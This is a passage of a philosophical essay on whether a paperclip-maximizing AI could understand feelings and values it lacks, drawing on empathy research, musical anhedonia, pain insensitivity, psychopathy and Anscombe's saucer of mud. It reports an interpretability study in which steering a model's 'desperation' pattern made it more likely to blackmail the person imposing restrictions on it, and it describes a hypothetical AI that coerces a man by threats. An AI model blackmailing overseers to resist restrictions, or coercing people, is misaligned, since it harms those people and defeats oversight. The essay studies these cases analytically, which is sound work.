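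Some networks had clear mirror patterns. In one that chose the labelled move 92% of the time, four of the 17 first-layer neurons became more active when either character was in distress. But their strongest shared effect was to make Frog leap, which gets Frog away from rough ground. One of the network's two routes to helping used neurons that responded mainly to Toad's distress, and no mirror neurons. The other used both kinds. Wyrick regards this second route as a functional analogue of empathy, although its largest input came from a neuron that responded mainly to Toad.

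The average mirror score peaked early in training and then fell while the network kept improving. Byrnes would expect something similar from a learner that first lumps self and other together and later separates them, though Wyrick measured neuron activity, not predicted reward.

The experiment is weak evidence that such networks could come to care. The game marks a distressed character with the number 9, whether it is Frog or Toad, so a neuron that only detected a 9 would count as a mirror neuron. The networks also received no reward that they could have mistakenly extended to Toad. They helped because the labelling program marked helping as the right move, and it was the right move partly because a stuck Toad delays Frog.

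Research on a large language model bears more directly on Millidge's assumption that the same feeling in oneself and in someone else will have nearly the same code, and counts against it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found patterns of internal activity corresponding to 171 emotion words, then examined dialogues in which they varied the two speakers' emotions independently. The pattern for fear in the person speaking, for example, was almost at right angles to the pattern for fear in the other person.

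However, the model distinguished between the current speaker and everyone else. It used much the same pattern for a frightened speaker whether that was the AI assistant, a human user or an invented character. It therefore had no special pattern for the assistant's own emotions, and Millidge was closer to the truth on that point.

Developers can also try to create overlap deliberately. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024) describes a method intended to make a language model less deceptive. The method gives the model a text about itself and a matching text about someone else, measures how much its internal activity differs between them, and trains it to reduce the difference. If Byrnes is right, later training could undo the overlap wherever the model did better by distinguishing itself from others.

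### The simulated sufferer

An agent that avoids empathy and builds explicit models might still end up with feelings inside it, if the commenter in Pearce's thread was right that an accurate enough model of a sufferer would itself suffer. Yudkowsky's *Nonperson Predicates* compares the problem to the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers deduced that Neptune existed from small deviations in the path of Uranus, which they noticed by calculating, moment by moment, where a simplified Uranus ought to be. Similarly, the most accurate model of a person may have to go through something very like her thoughts. If asked whether it was conscious, the model would say yes for much the same reason that she would.

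Yudkowsky's moral worry was that an AI testing many hypotheses about people might create trillions of conscious beings and delete each one when its predictions failed. The possibility also matters for Pearce's premise, because if predicting a sufferer perfectly means creating one, a perfect predictor has experiential understanding in a part of itself. The separate model that Yudkowsky recommends in *Sympathetic Minds* could be such a part. Pearce cannot use this argument against a digital machine, since he believes that digital computers are not conscious.

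One reply is that a model can be accurate without copying the causal structure of what it models. A tide table can give the right time for high water without containing anything that moves like the sea. Likewise, an agent might use a large store of regularities to predict what people in pain will do, without any process that works as pain does in a brain. The emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 may be a modest example. They help the model predict what an emotional person will write next, but Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that they maintain a lasting emotional state in any one character. They also say that the patterns do not imply that the model feels anything.

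Yudkowsky anticipated this reply and asked how anyone could know that a simplified model was not conscious. Its simplified parts still interact, and together they might be sentient. The reply is also harder to defend when the agent has to predict more. A few regularities may be enough to predict that someone will pull her hand out of a fire, but predicting everything she will write about the burn over the next ten years might take a model that shares much more of her structure. Nobody knows how much of her structure it would need to share, or how much would be enough for it to suffer.

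The other reply, which also came up in Pearce's thread, is that the model does suffer, but its suffering need not affect what the agent does. Suppose a paperclip maximizer runs a detailed simulation of a man to find out whether he will hand over his factory if it threatens him. The simulated man is terrified, and his terror makes him plead and then give in. The part of the machine that chooses plans receives only the prediction that he will hand over the factory, so his terror affects its choice only through that prediction.

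A paperclip maximizer would have an instrumental reason to keep such a wall in place, because the wall preserves its goal. If the simulated man's wishes began to influence its plans, it would make fewer paperclips. One could object that the machine as a whole does not understand terror if the part that feels it is walled off from the part that plans. That may be so, but it doesn't help Pearce, because the machine could then predict the man perfectly without understanding his terror.

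Trained networks do not automatically keep their representations of other people's emotions from affecting their own behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues derived emotion patterns from stories about fictional characters, then strengthened the pattern for desperation in an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it played an AI assistant facing new restrictions. The assistant became substantially more likely to blackmail the man responsible for the restrictions. The model also uses this pattern to represent other people's desperation, but strengthening it made the assistant act desperate without giving it any evident concern for desperate people.

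## What do people who lack a pleasure or a pain understand of it?

Psychologists have found real people like Walter, the invented man who gets no pleasure from his partner's piano playing. Researchers have also studied people who have never felt physical pain. Both groups bear on Pearce's premise that an agent has to feel something to know how it feels, and on the weaker idea that a mind without a feeling will be bad at recognising it in others. The samples are small, and most of the researchers wanted to learn how the brain handles reward or pain, so their tests only partly separate predicting a feeling, having it, seeing the point of its object and being moved.

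### People who do not enjoy music

People with musical anhedonia get little or no pleasure from music, although they hear it normally and enjoy other things. *Dissociation between musical and monetary reward responses in specific musical anhedonia* (Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2014) found the condition in healthy people who were not depressed. It compared three groups of ten volunteers who had scored high, average or low on a questionnaire about how rewarding they found music. The volunteers rated their pleasure while listening to pleasant pieces, and sensors recorded their heart rate and the electrical conductance of their skin, which rises with emotional arousal. The low scorers reported the least pleasure and the fewest chills, and their bodies hardly reacted, but they responded normally to a chance to win money. Twenty-six of the thirty volunteers came back a year later, with similar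 results. The low scorers could also recognise the emotions that music expresses, according to *Musical anhedonia*, a review by Bernardini, Scarponi and colleagues (2020).

A person can therefore hear that a piece is sad or joyful and get no pleasure from it. This is predictive understanding without the experience, but it is limited, because anyone with good hearing can learn that slow pieces in a minor key usually count as sad. The researchers did not ask the low scorers which of two recordings a music lover would switch off, a question Walter could answer about Ines. They also did not ask whether music seemed worth listening to, so the experiment doesn't test appreciation.

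Brain scans suggest how someone can hear music without enjoying it. In *Neural correlates of specific musical anhedonia* (2016), Martínez-Molina and colleagues scanned three groups of 15 students while they listened to music and while they gambled for money. In the students who found music least rewarding, the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, responded weakly to music but normally to gambling. Its activity was also less closely tied to that of the right auditory cortex. The review *Understanding individual differences to specific rewards through music* (2026) proposes that enjoying something depends on both the reward system as a whole and its links to particular kinds of perception. In *Multiple genetic pathways to music enjoyment* (2025), Bignardi, Wesseldijk and colleagues found that the genetic influences on enjoying music are largely distinct from those on perceiving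 it.

People with musical anhedonia may not lack pleasure in music as completely as the name suggests. In *The pleasurable urge to move to music*, Romkey, Matthews and colleagues (2025) played ten-second rhythmic patterns of computer-generated piano to 17 people with musical anhedonia and 17 others of similar age, sex and musical training. After each pattern, the listeners rated their pleasure and how much they wanted to move. The researchers expected the first group to report less pleasure but found no significant difference on either rating. They suggest that the urge to move may make up for the missing pleasure. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and the result may not hold for longer pieces such as sonatas. But if people with musical anhedonia do enjoy rhythm, they have some direct experience of what other listeners enjoy.

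This also makes it harder to say how many people are like Walter. *Understanding why music is not rewarding for everyone*, from the University of Barcelona's neuroscience institute (UBneuro), reports that about 10% of people have very low sensitivity to music. That figure partly reflects a convention, because researchers have usually counted the lowest-scoring tenth as having musical anhedonia.

Some people enjoy music for decades and then lose that pleasure because of a brain injury. Bernardini and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man who found music dull after a stroke but could still perceive the emotions in it. A 43-year-old man lost his interest in music and also became severely impaired at recognising the emotions in it. After a brain haemorrhage, a 63-year-old professional chorus conductor could no longer feel anything when he listened to music. His perception and expression of music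 were normal when tested, but while conducting he had trouble hearing the inner voices, the altos and tenors, and he had become a worse judge of whether music made sense.

The haemorrhage may have damaged the patient's hearing and his enjoyment of music separately, since he also had trouble following a conversation in a noisy room. His case therefore does not establish that pleasure had guided his listening. Unlike people with lifelong musical anhedonia, he could remember loving music. A patient like this might still see why others arrange their lives around it, though the case reports do not cover that question.

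### People who do not feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain have abnormal pain fibres from birth and feel little or no physical pain. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested what these patients know about other people's pain. When asked how much painful situations described in words would hurt, the patients gave ratings that did not differ from those of ordinary people. They were also about as ready to see pain in a face. But when they watched video clips of injuries in which the victim did not visibly or audibly react, they rated the injuries as significantly less painful than ordinary people did, varied more among themselves, and found the clips less upsetting.

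A person who cannot feel pain can learn about it most easily from other people, by hearing that burns hurt and seeing how people look when they are burned. The clips included no descriptions or faces, so the patients had to judge the pain from the injury itself. Patients with more emotional empathy, meaning a stronger tendency to respond to other people's feelings, underrated the pain less. Among people who feel pain normally, emotional empathy made no such difference to the ratings.

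These tests mainly measure predictive understanding. They do not settle whether the patients know how pain feels, and Pearce could say that the patients have only learned which events other people call painful. The patients' weaker distress at the clips is also relevant to whether they are moved, because someone who is not upset by the sight of an injury has one less reason to help. The comparison group is an imperfect standard, because the researchers measured how far the patients' ratings differed from other people's, and other people may also misjudge how much an injury hurts.

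*The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a later study in which Danziger's group scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 other people while they watched injuries and faces in pain. The insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, which earlier researchers had associated with pain, became active in both groups. Since the patients had never felt pain, this counts against the popular theory that such activity is the observer's own pain circuits copying what the victim feels. Danziger's team suggested that these regions respond to how distressing a sight is. The same regions are involved in grief and in the hurt of social exclusion, so the patients may have drawn on those experiences to understand other people's pain.

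An experiment on people who do feel pain supports the copying theory. Ruetgen and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, used a placebo to dull volunteers' pain and found that it also lowered their empathy for other people's pain. When the researchers gave a drug that blocks the body's opioids, the placebo had neither effect.

The two findings are compatible if there is more than one way to understand pain. Ordinary people may use their own pain because it is quick and available, and patients may take a slower route. Danziger's scans offer some support for this. Activity in the two regions rose together with physical arousal in the ordinary observers but not in the patients. Patients who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire had more activity in areas used for taking another person's perspective. The patients seem to have been working out what the ordinary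 observers were simulating, but a correlation in 13 people is weak evidence for this.

*Pain suffering and the self* treats pain-insensitive patients as striking evidence that people can feel distress at the sight of an injury without having pain of their own. Danziger's first study also found this distress in such patients, but it was weaker than other people's.

Being in a lot of pain does not guarantee sympathy for others. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* compared healthy people with people whose spinal cords were completely severed at chest level. The injured group reported less concern for others and less inclination to take their point of view. The paper attributes a less helpful attitude partly to chronic pain. The effects of pain are hard to separate from those of losing sensation and the injury's other consequences, but the result does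 not support the idea that being in pain makes people care about the pain of others.

### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, a lack of empathy and a readiness to manipulate people. Psychopathic people can feel pain and want to avoid it, so they are an obvious counterexample to Pearce's claim that whoever knows agony will try to prevent it in others. He could reply that they don't fully understand the agony of others, so it matters whether they are bad at recognising other people's feelings or only indifferent to them.

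In *Dissecting empathy*, Lockwood and colleagues distinguished sharing another person's feelings from working out what that person thinks or feels. According to the review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, they tested both abilities in 110 volunteers aged 18 to 33. Volunteers with more psychopathic traits shared other people's feelings less but were no worse at working them out. Those with more autistic traits were worse at working them out but shared them no less. However, the volunteers were members of the public, and few would have met the criteria for psychopathy.

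Studies of people with more severe traits have found something similar. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* reports that several groups of adults with psychopathy, and of young people with callous traits, passed tests of perspective-taking without substantial difficulty. In two of these studies, the participants gave the right answers while their brains responded unusually. In one, callous adolescents judged cartoons correctly, but their amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less than it did in other adolescents. They may have found the answers without relying on emotion. But the researchers measured the response over the whole trial, so the weaker response may only show that the cartoons affected them less when they first saw them.

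Asking such people to imagine someone else's pain does not seem to make up for the difference. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners and found that imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in those with psychopathy. In *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing*, 100 female students looked at pictures of injuries while imagining that the injury was their own or someone else's. When they imagined that it was someone else's, the more callous students had a weaker brain response of a kind that indicates sustained attention to something important. There was no such difference when they imagined that it was their own.

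In that experiment, the students had all felt pain themselves, and they all saw the same sort of picture. Their responses to the thought that somebody else was hurt varied with how callous they were. Pearce's argument has the same gap between empathy and sympathy where he moves from one's own agony to everyone's. The students may also have differed in how well they understood the pain, since people pay less attention to what they don't care about, but none of them lacked the relevant feeling.

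Knowing right from wrong is a further ability. To test it, psychologists often ask people to separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Hitting a classmate, for example, would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas talking in class is wrong only because a rule forbids it. The psychologist James Blair claimed that psychopathic people do badly on this test because they lack empathy. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave prisoners a version of the test and told them that exactly half of the acts belonged in each category. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that psychopathy as a whole did not predict worse performance and that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in answers. But prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist, which covers traits such as callousness, did worse.

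*Psychopaths and blame* interprets this result cautiously. Knowing that there were equal numbers of each kind made the task easier, and an intelligent person can pick up the pattern in how others use the word "wrong". Such a person would be using the word in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong, as R. M. Hare thought amoralists do. Those with the emotional deficit did worse, which suggests that this works only up to a point. When the pattern doesn't settle a case, people have to rely on their own emotional reactions, which were weak in some of the prisoners.

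*Rational, emotional, or both?* cites a 2010 study by Maaike Cima and colleagues, among others, for the explanation that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but lack the motivation to act accordingly. It adds that psychopathy is associated with choosing to harm one person to save several, but not with judging that this is the right thing to do, as one would expect if such people can make the usual judgement but are less moved by it. An internalist can still deny that the judgement is sincere, and a questionnaire will not settle whether it is.

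Other evidence suggests that people high in psychopathy also know society's moral standards somewhat less well. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews a study in which some American online workers gave their own view of actions in moral dilemmas and others said how society would judge those actions. The answers suggested that people high in psychopathy both misjudge society's standards and have different ones themselves. People who don't care about a rule may have little reason to learn exactly what it is.

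### Feelings one has had before

People also misjudge feelings they know well. The economist George Loewenstein calls one such error the hot-cold empathy gap. Someone in a "cold" state, who is not hungry, afraid or craving anything, underestimates how much a "hot" state would change what he wants. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* gives the example of smokers who, when not craving a cigarette, underestimated how much they would value one during a later craving. Researchers have found similar errors about thirst and performing in public, and among people addicted to heroin. The gap also affects how people judge others' impulsive behaviour and social pain.

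A smoker has had the craving thousands of times, so his mistake can't come from never having felt it. He remembers that cravings are strong, but the memory doesn't influence his forecast the way a craving influences his choices. Feeling something once, as Walter did when the fever made him enjoy the slow movement, may therefore improve a person's predictions less than one would expect. It may help more to have the feeling while making the prediction.

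The ordinary observers in Danziger's experiment were presumably not in pain while they watched the clips, so they may also have rated the injuries too low. If so, the patients were less accurate than people who were themselves only moderately accurate.

However, a cold observer can correct for a bias he knows about. A smoker who has read about the gap can throw away his cigarettes and refuse to trust his present calm. This correction relies on explicit modelling rather than feeling, so someone who has never smoked can make it too. The evidence on hot and cold states therefore does not clearly show that sharing a feeling leads to a better understanding of it than studying it does.

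### Opponents' values

Understanding what someone values is a different problem from understanding a sensation. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, tested how well Americans could describe the moral concerns of the two political sides. Their 2,212 participants, visitors to a psychology research website, were 1,174 liberals, 538 moderates and 500 conservatives. The questionnaire covered five concerns: preventing harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. On average, liberals care more than conservatives about the first two, and conservatives care more about the other three. Participants answered parts of the questionnaire as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would, and the researchers compared these guesses with liberals' and conservatives' own answers.

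People across the political spectrum knew which side cared more about what, but they exaggerated the differences. On six-point scales, liberals and conservatives actually differed by 0.57 points on average, while participants expected a difference of 1.41. Even participants at the two political extremes differed by only 0.98.

Liberals were the least accurate about both sides. Graham and colleagues had considered in advance that this might happen because a liberal who feels nothing moral in loyalty, authority or purity may be unable to explain why conservatives support policies that seem harmful or unfair, and may conclude that conservatives don't mind harm and unfairness. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since the largest errors were liberals' underestimates of how much conservatives care about preventing harm and about fairness.

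These are the concerns that liberals hold most strongly, so their worst mistake was to overlook a value they shared with their opponents. They may have made it because they failed to see the appeal of other values. If so, appreciation can help prediction even where the two are distinct, because an observer who can't see what an action is for is likely to invent a motive for it.

Sharing a value did not make people reliable judges of it, however. Conservatives overestimated how much conservatives care about loyalty, authority and purity, and moderates judged this slightly more accurately. Liberals also overestimated how much liberals care about harm and fairness. One reason may be that people picture the typical member of their group as more extreme than themselves.

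The study tests only whether people can predict answers to a questionnaire. A liberal could predict a conservative's answers perfectly and still see nothing good in purity. The sample also limits conclusions about the two sides. Graham and colleagues checked the real answers against a nationally representative survey, but the guesses all came from visitors to the website. They point out that the conservatives among these visitors may live among liberals and know them unusually well.

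### Other feelings to reason from

People seem to need a feeling least when they can judge someone else's from a face or a description. People who get no pleasure from music can hear sadness in it, and people who have never felt pain can see it in a grimace. The difficulties begin when observers have to infer what the evidence leaves out, as the patients did with the clips of silent injuries. Nobody has given people with musical anhedonia a test as hard as those clips, so it is hard to say whether their condition leaves more understanding intact than insensitivity to pain does. The cases also give conflicting evidence about what a feeling contributes. Among Danziger's patients, a strong disposition to respond to others partly made up for having no pain, whereas callous people feel pain but respond weakly to the thought of someone else's.

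None of these people lacks feelings altogether. A 2018 experiment by Mas-Herrero and colleagues, summarised by Bernardini and colleagues, compared 13 people with musical anhedonia with two other groups of 13. Those with musical anhedonia enjoyed paintings as much as people with an ordinary liking for music did, and emotional sounds affected them as much as anyone else. Even BW, a 53-year-old man and the most extreme case, had other pleasures. *White Matter Correlates of Musical Anhedonia* (Psyche Loui and colleagues, 2017) reports that he scored almost six standard deviations below average on the music questionnaire. On a broader questionnaire about physical pleasures, his answers indicated a lack of enjoyment for 91% of the items about sound but only 22% of the others, which was within the normal range. BW can therefore suppose that other people get from a symphony something like what he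 gets from a painting. Pain-insensitive patients can reason in the same way from grief, and callous people from their own injuries.

A paperclip maximizer might have no feeling on which to base such an analogy. It could be more like the emotionless creature that Deonna and Teroni imagined than like Walter. It would also lack a human brain, which all these people have. Someone with musical anhedonia, for example, has an intact reward system, and only its connection to hearing is weak.

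The human evidence doesn't show how far studying millions of injuries could replace feeling in such a machine. Among Danziger's patients, those with the least emotional empathy underrated the silent injuries most, so a machine with none might be expected to underrate them badly. But the patients were people of ordinary abilities who had seen a limited number of injuries. A machine that had studied millions, together with what the victims later said and did, would have to guess much less.

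## Must a goal look good in some way before anyone can understand it?

Most people think music is worth hearing and pain worth avoiding, even if some of them lack the feelings involved. Other goals are hard to understand because nothing about their objects seems worth wanting. The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man who says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it. Grimm's mud collector is based on this man.

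Anscombe thought that anyone who took this man seriously would keep looking for something desirable about the mud. Perhaps it will soothe his sunburn, or he needs it for a play. If he replies that people can want anything, and that he happens to want this, she calls his reply "fair nonsense". He hasn't given a desirability characterization, a description that shows what is desirable about the thing. "It will soothe my sunburn" would have been enough, even if mud does nothing for sunburn. But as Bond (1981) points out in *On Desiring the Desirable*, Anscombe allows only some mistakes. The man can be wrong about whether mud relieves pain, but relief from pain has to be a real form of good.

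Anscombe accepted that people can act for no particular reason. They doodle, for example, and nobody finds this baffling. But she thought that if people always answered "Why did you do that?" with "For no particular reason", the question would have no use, and there would be no intentional action. She also thought that this answer makes no sense in some cases, such as when a man hunts out all the green books in his house and spreads them carefully on the roof.

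Philosophers often cite these examples in support of the guise of the good, the view that an agent sees whatever it wants as good in some respect. Scholars disagree about whether Anscombe held this view, which Orsi (2015), in *The Guise of the Good*, traces back to Plato. Orsi explains that "good" stands in for more specific ideas, such as the agreeable, the beautiful or the lesser evil. A burglar easily fits the view, because he sees something good in having the money. Tenenbaum (2013), in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Guise of the Good*, distinguishes the view from motivational internalism, which concerns whether moral judgements move people. An amoralist who ignores his own moral judgements may still see something good in everything he does.

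Warren Quinn imagined a man in a state that makes him turn on every radio within reach. The man doesn't want to hear music or the news, and he doesn't care whether the radio is tuned to a station. Quinn was arguing against philosophers who think that reasons for acting are based on feelings and desires, rather than on beliefs about what is good. The man's state explains why he turns on radios, but Quinn thought it gave him no reason to do so.

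### A bare desire for paperclips

These philosophers' examples apply easily to paperclips. Suppose a man who collects them says that he likes how they shine, or that he is two short of a complete set of pre-war designs. Many people would find the hobby odd, but they would see what he gets out of it.

A paperclip maximizer could not give either answer truthfully. It would melt down the complete set if the metal made one extra paperclip, and it has no need to hold paper together. It can explain every intermediate step, such as buying a steelworks, by saying that it will lead to more paperclips, but it cannot say what is good about having more paperclips. On Anscombe's view, "it wants paperclips" would then not describe even a strange desire, and she would need another word for the state that makes the machine behave as it does.

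The machine would be no easier to understand if it said that paperclips are good in themselves. Yao (2019) makes this point about the mud in *The Undesirable & the Adesirable*. If the man says that having a saucer of mud is intrinsically good, his listeners will still ask what is good about it.

### Knowing exactly what someone wants

Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, thinks that much of the puzzle about the mud comes from grammar. "I want a fish" means "I want to eat a fish" in a restaurant, and "I want to catch a fish" when said by someone holding a rod on a riverbank. Listeners fill in the verb because they know what people usually do with fish. They don't know what people usually do with saucers of mud, so they can't tell what would satisfy the man. But if he says that he wants someone to bring him a saucer of mud and put it in his hands,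 they know exactly what he wants, and that is why they can conclude that he is weird.

Lenman distinguishes two senses of "unintelligible". A desire can be baffling even when we know what would satisfy it, as when a passenger wants the most uncomfortable seat on the plane. In a stricter sense, a desire is unintelligible if nobody can tell what it is a desire for. Lenman thinks Anscombe needed to show that some desires are unintelligible in the stricter sense, but showed only that some are baffling. If he is right, a machine's desire for paperclips is intelligible, because "that there be as many paperclips as possible" fully describes what the machine wants, apart from borderline cases of what counts as a paperclip.

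Anscombe's strong word "nonsense" gives some support to Lenman's reading. But Yao quotes her saying, about the green books, that she is not excluding a form of words from the language and that the trouble is that "we cannot understand such a man". Spelling out what someone wants does not remove this trouble. Yao mentions a compulsive hand-washer who wants to wash her hands seven more times. Her desire is specific, but an observer may still have no idea what she sees in it.

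Lenman answers Quinn by arguing that philosophers will not find out what reasons are by examining a single disconnected desire. His answer does not depend on grammar, since turning on a radio is already a well-defined thing to want. An ordinary man turns on the radio because he expects to enjoy the music. He also wants pleasure later in life, fears that he would regret a joyless life, and knows that people tend to avoid those who never have any fun. His action makes sense as part of this pattern. On Lenman's account, desirability characterizations are the "children rather than the parents" of people's stable habits of wanting and liking things.

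This would explain why a desire for paperclips is baffling without ruling it out. Lenman imagines a creature that only ever wants to keep eating plankton, and he doubts that it would form the concept of a reason. A paperclip maximizer has many instrumental goals, but its terminal goals are as sparse as the plankton-eater's. It could want paperclips, in Lenman's sense of wanting, without having anything much like a human's reasons for wanting them.

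### Wanting what is bad

Other critics argue that people often want things without seeing any good in them. Michael Stocker (1979) pointed out that a person in a foul or desperate mood may want to destroy something valuable because destroying it would be bad. David Velleman (1992) discussed Satan, who seems to pursue evil because it is evil. Anscombe held that Satan values the freedom of a will that refuses to submit. Velleman objected that this Satan would still be a "rather sappy" lover of the good.

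Orsi sorts and compares several ways that defenders of the guise of the good handle such cases. Joseph Raz denies that a perverse person acts for reasons, but thinks we can understand such a person because deliberately inverting values has its own allure. Others lower the standard for what counts as seeing something as good. Gary Watson described a squash player who, after losing, feels an urge to smash his racket into his opponent, although he sees no value in doing so. Tenenbaum compares this to an optical illusion in which one line looks longer than another even to someone who has measured them. Hitting the opponent could likewise appear good to the player even though he believes it isn't.

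Tenenbaum suspects that neither side can win by trading examples. But even if Stocker and Velleman are right, their examples don't make the appeal of paperclips any easier to understand. Satan has to know what is good to aim at its opposite, so anyone who knows what people value can work out what attracts him. The squash player is angry at losing, and most people have been angry. These agents may not see their goals as good, but their goals depend on ordinary human values and emotions in a way the machine's does not.

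The weaker idea of "appearing good" also creates a problem for anyone who wants to use the guise of the good against a paperclip maximizer. If something appears good to an agent merely because the agent is disposed to pursue it, then paperclips appear good to the maximizer. Velleman and Peter Railton make a similar complaint about the whole theory. If "good" means whatever an agent aims at, the theory is trivially true, and if it means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, people obviously aim at other things as well. Tenenbaum thinks a meaning between these two is possible. But to exclude paperclips, a defender needs a meaning definite enough to explain why relief from sunburn qualifies and a large number of paperclips does not.

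### Making sense to oneself

In *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, Boswell (2018) is concerned with whether an action makes sense to the person doing it. He describes a man named Dave who saw a car approaching as he walked down a quiet street one night. It occurred to Dave that he should kneel in front of it, and he did. The car stopped just in time, and the driver got out and asked what he was doing. Dave had no idea, and some 25 years later he still couldn't explain it.

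Dave thought that he should kneel, so he saw kneeling as good in a very general sense. But Boswell concludes that to act for a reason of one's own, one has to see some specific kind of good in the action. Kneeling would have made sense to Dave if he had believed that it would save five children tied to the road farther ahead. People usually name the specific kind of good with a thick concept, such as "charitable", which both describes and evaluates.

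Boswell uses this to answer an objection from Kieran Setiya. Suppose a woman drinks coffee because she loves Sophocles. Setiya pointed out that this is baffling even if she considers her love of Sophocles a reason to drink coffee. Boswell agrees, but says that the story still does not mention any specific good. If she thinks that drinking coffee honours Sophocles, people may wonder how she came to believe this, but they can see what she is trying to do. The same holds for belief, he says. Nobody can support a belief just by saying that it is true, because support has to come from something more particular.

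Recognising the kind of good is not always enough either. Boswell considers a miser who judges that giving his employees bonuses would be charitable but is unmoved by the idea. On Boswell's account, the miser judges correctly but has not really seen, or appreciated, the value of giving them.

Yudkowsky's paperclip maximizer can do all its predicting and choosing without seeing anything good about paperclips, so it would not be acting for reasons in Boswell's sense. But Boswell's condition applies only to acting for a reason, so it does not rule out an agent doing things that make no sense to it, as Dave did when he knelt.

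The machine in the parity reply to Pearce, which feels "clippiness" when it thinks of paperclips, would be a harder case. It would have something specific in mind, but no one else could recognise it as a kind of good. Boswell's examples are all familiar human goods, such as honour, winning a game and saving lives, so it is unclear whether he would count clippiness as a good.

### Resentment and fear

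Yao starts from P. F. Strawson's observation that people usually treat each other as participants in a relationship, and so feel resentment, indignation, admiration or love. When someone's behaviour makes no sense to them, people tend to take a more detached attitude instead, and try to manage, treat or study him, or keep their distance. Yao proposes that a desire is intelligible, in the sense that interests defenders of the guise of the good, if it can be the object of participant attitudes such as resentment or admiration.

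A genocidal Nazi officer's desires are intelligible by this standard. His goal is appalling, but people can see how a human being might mistakenly think it good, and so they condemn him. The man with the green books has done nothing terrible, yet nobody knows how to praise or blame him. He is calm and could stop whenever he liked, but that doesn't make his desire easier to understand. If he explains that the books keep woodpeckers off the roof, or that they are a work of art, people can argue with him.

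Learning more about an unintelligible desire may not make it intelligible. Michael Smith suggested that a man's lifelong desire to drink a can of paint at least partly justifies drinking it. Yao replies that knowing how long he has had the desire does not make it any more intelligible. If he also approves of the desire and hopes it will always guide his actions, he becomes even more baffling.

Yao nevertheless rejects the guise of the good, because she thinks a desire can be intelligible without its object seeming good. "Because it's so shiny!" clearly explains why someone wants a thing, and the speaker need not think that shininess is good. The same holds for more refined attractions, since a person can become a better judge of charm in conversation and still consider it merely charming. Yao thinks a desire is intelligible only if it is for something that human beings find naturally attractive.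 She calls everything else "adesirable", including drinking paint and endlessly counting blades of grass. She takes the idea from Aristotle, who put eating earth in the same "beastly" category as ripping a child from the womb, and called such states less grave than vice but more frightening.

On this account, people can understand the man who likes shiny paperclips but not the paperclip maximizer. They would have good reason to fear the machine, but resenting it would be inappropriate. They would have to treat it as a device with dangerous levers, which is much how Yudkowsky thinks it would treat them.

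Yao is describing the limits of human desire, and a species that found different things attractive would presumably have different limits. Its members might find paperclips attractive and be unable to understand why anyone wants charm.

### Pain on Tuesdays

Parfit imagined a man who is indifferent to any pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. This man is less alien than a paperclip maximizer, but he can't say why Tuesdays are different. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends him and other "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values are very strange but fit together perfectly.

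The philosopher Richard Chappell describes and replies to Street's argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street first considers a man who stops being indifferent to Tuesday's pain when Tuesday begins. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he does all he can to escape it. His earlier and later selves work against each other, almost as if a different agent took over his body each week. She therefore prefers to discuss a man whose preferences never change, even on Tuesdays.

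Street asks her readers to imagine this man, named Indy, in detail. Perhaps some bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he feels pain but is calm and detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be while walking on hot coals, and he doesn't suffer in the ordinary way. Once we know this, his habit of booking operations for Tuesdays no longer seems so obviously irrational.

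Chappell thinks that Indy is not the man Parfit had in mind. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday. He may therefore care about how the pain feels and not about what day it is. To test this, Chappell offers him a choice between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday, caused by a machine that also convinces him it is Wednesday, so that his usual detachment doesn't help. A man who is really indifferent to Tuesday pain will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering instead, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he does choose the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit's man seemed.

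Indy's history helps because it supplies what Anscombe asked for. We learn that he suffers less on Tuesdays, and everyone can see what is good about suffering less. Other histories might not help in this way. Engineers could explain exactly how training gave a machine the goal of making paperclips without revealing anything attractive about paperclips.

Chappell's reply also leaves open whether someone could be indifferent as Parfit described. Chappell thinks such a man would be irrational, but he can easily say what the man would choose. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* uses the case to cast doubt on the paperclip maximizer. It argues that evolution built people to breed, yet they worked out that future-Tuesday indifference is irrational, so an AI might work this out too. But the argument needs a reason to think that skill at prediction and planning would reveal the mistake.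 As Bostrom noted, Parfit's man could have that skill and keep his preference.

### A limit on goals or on appreciation

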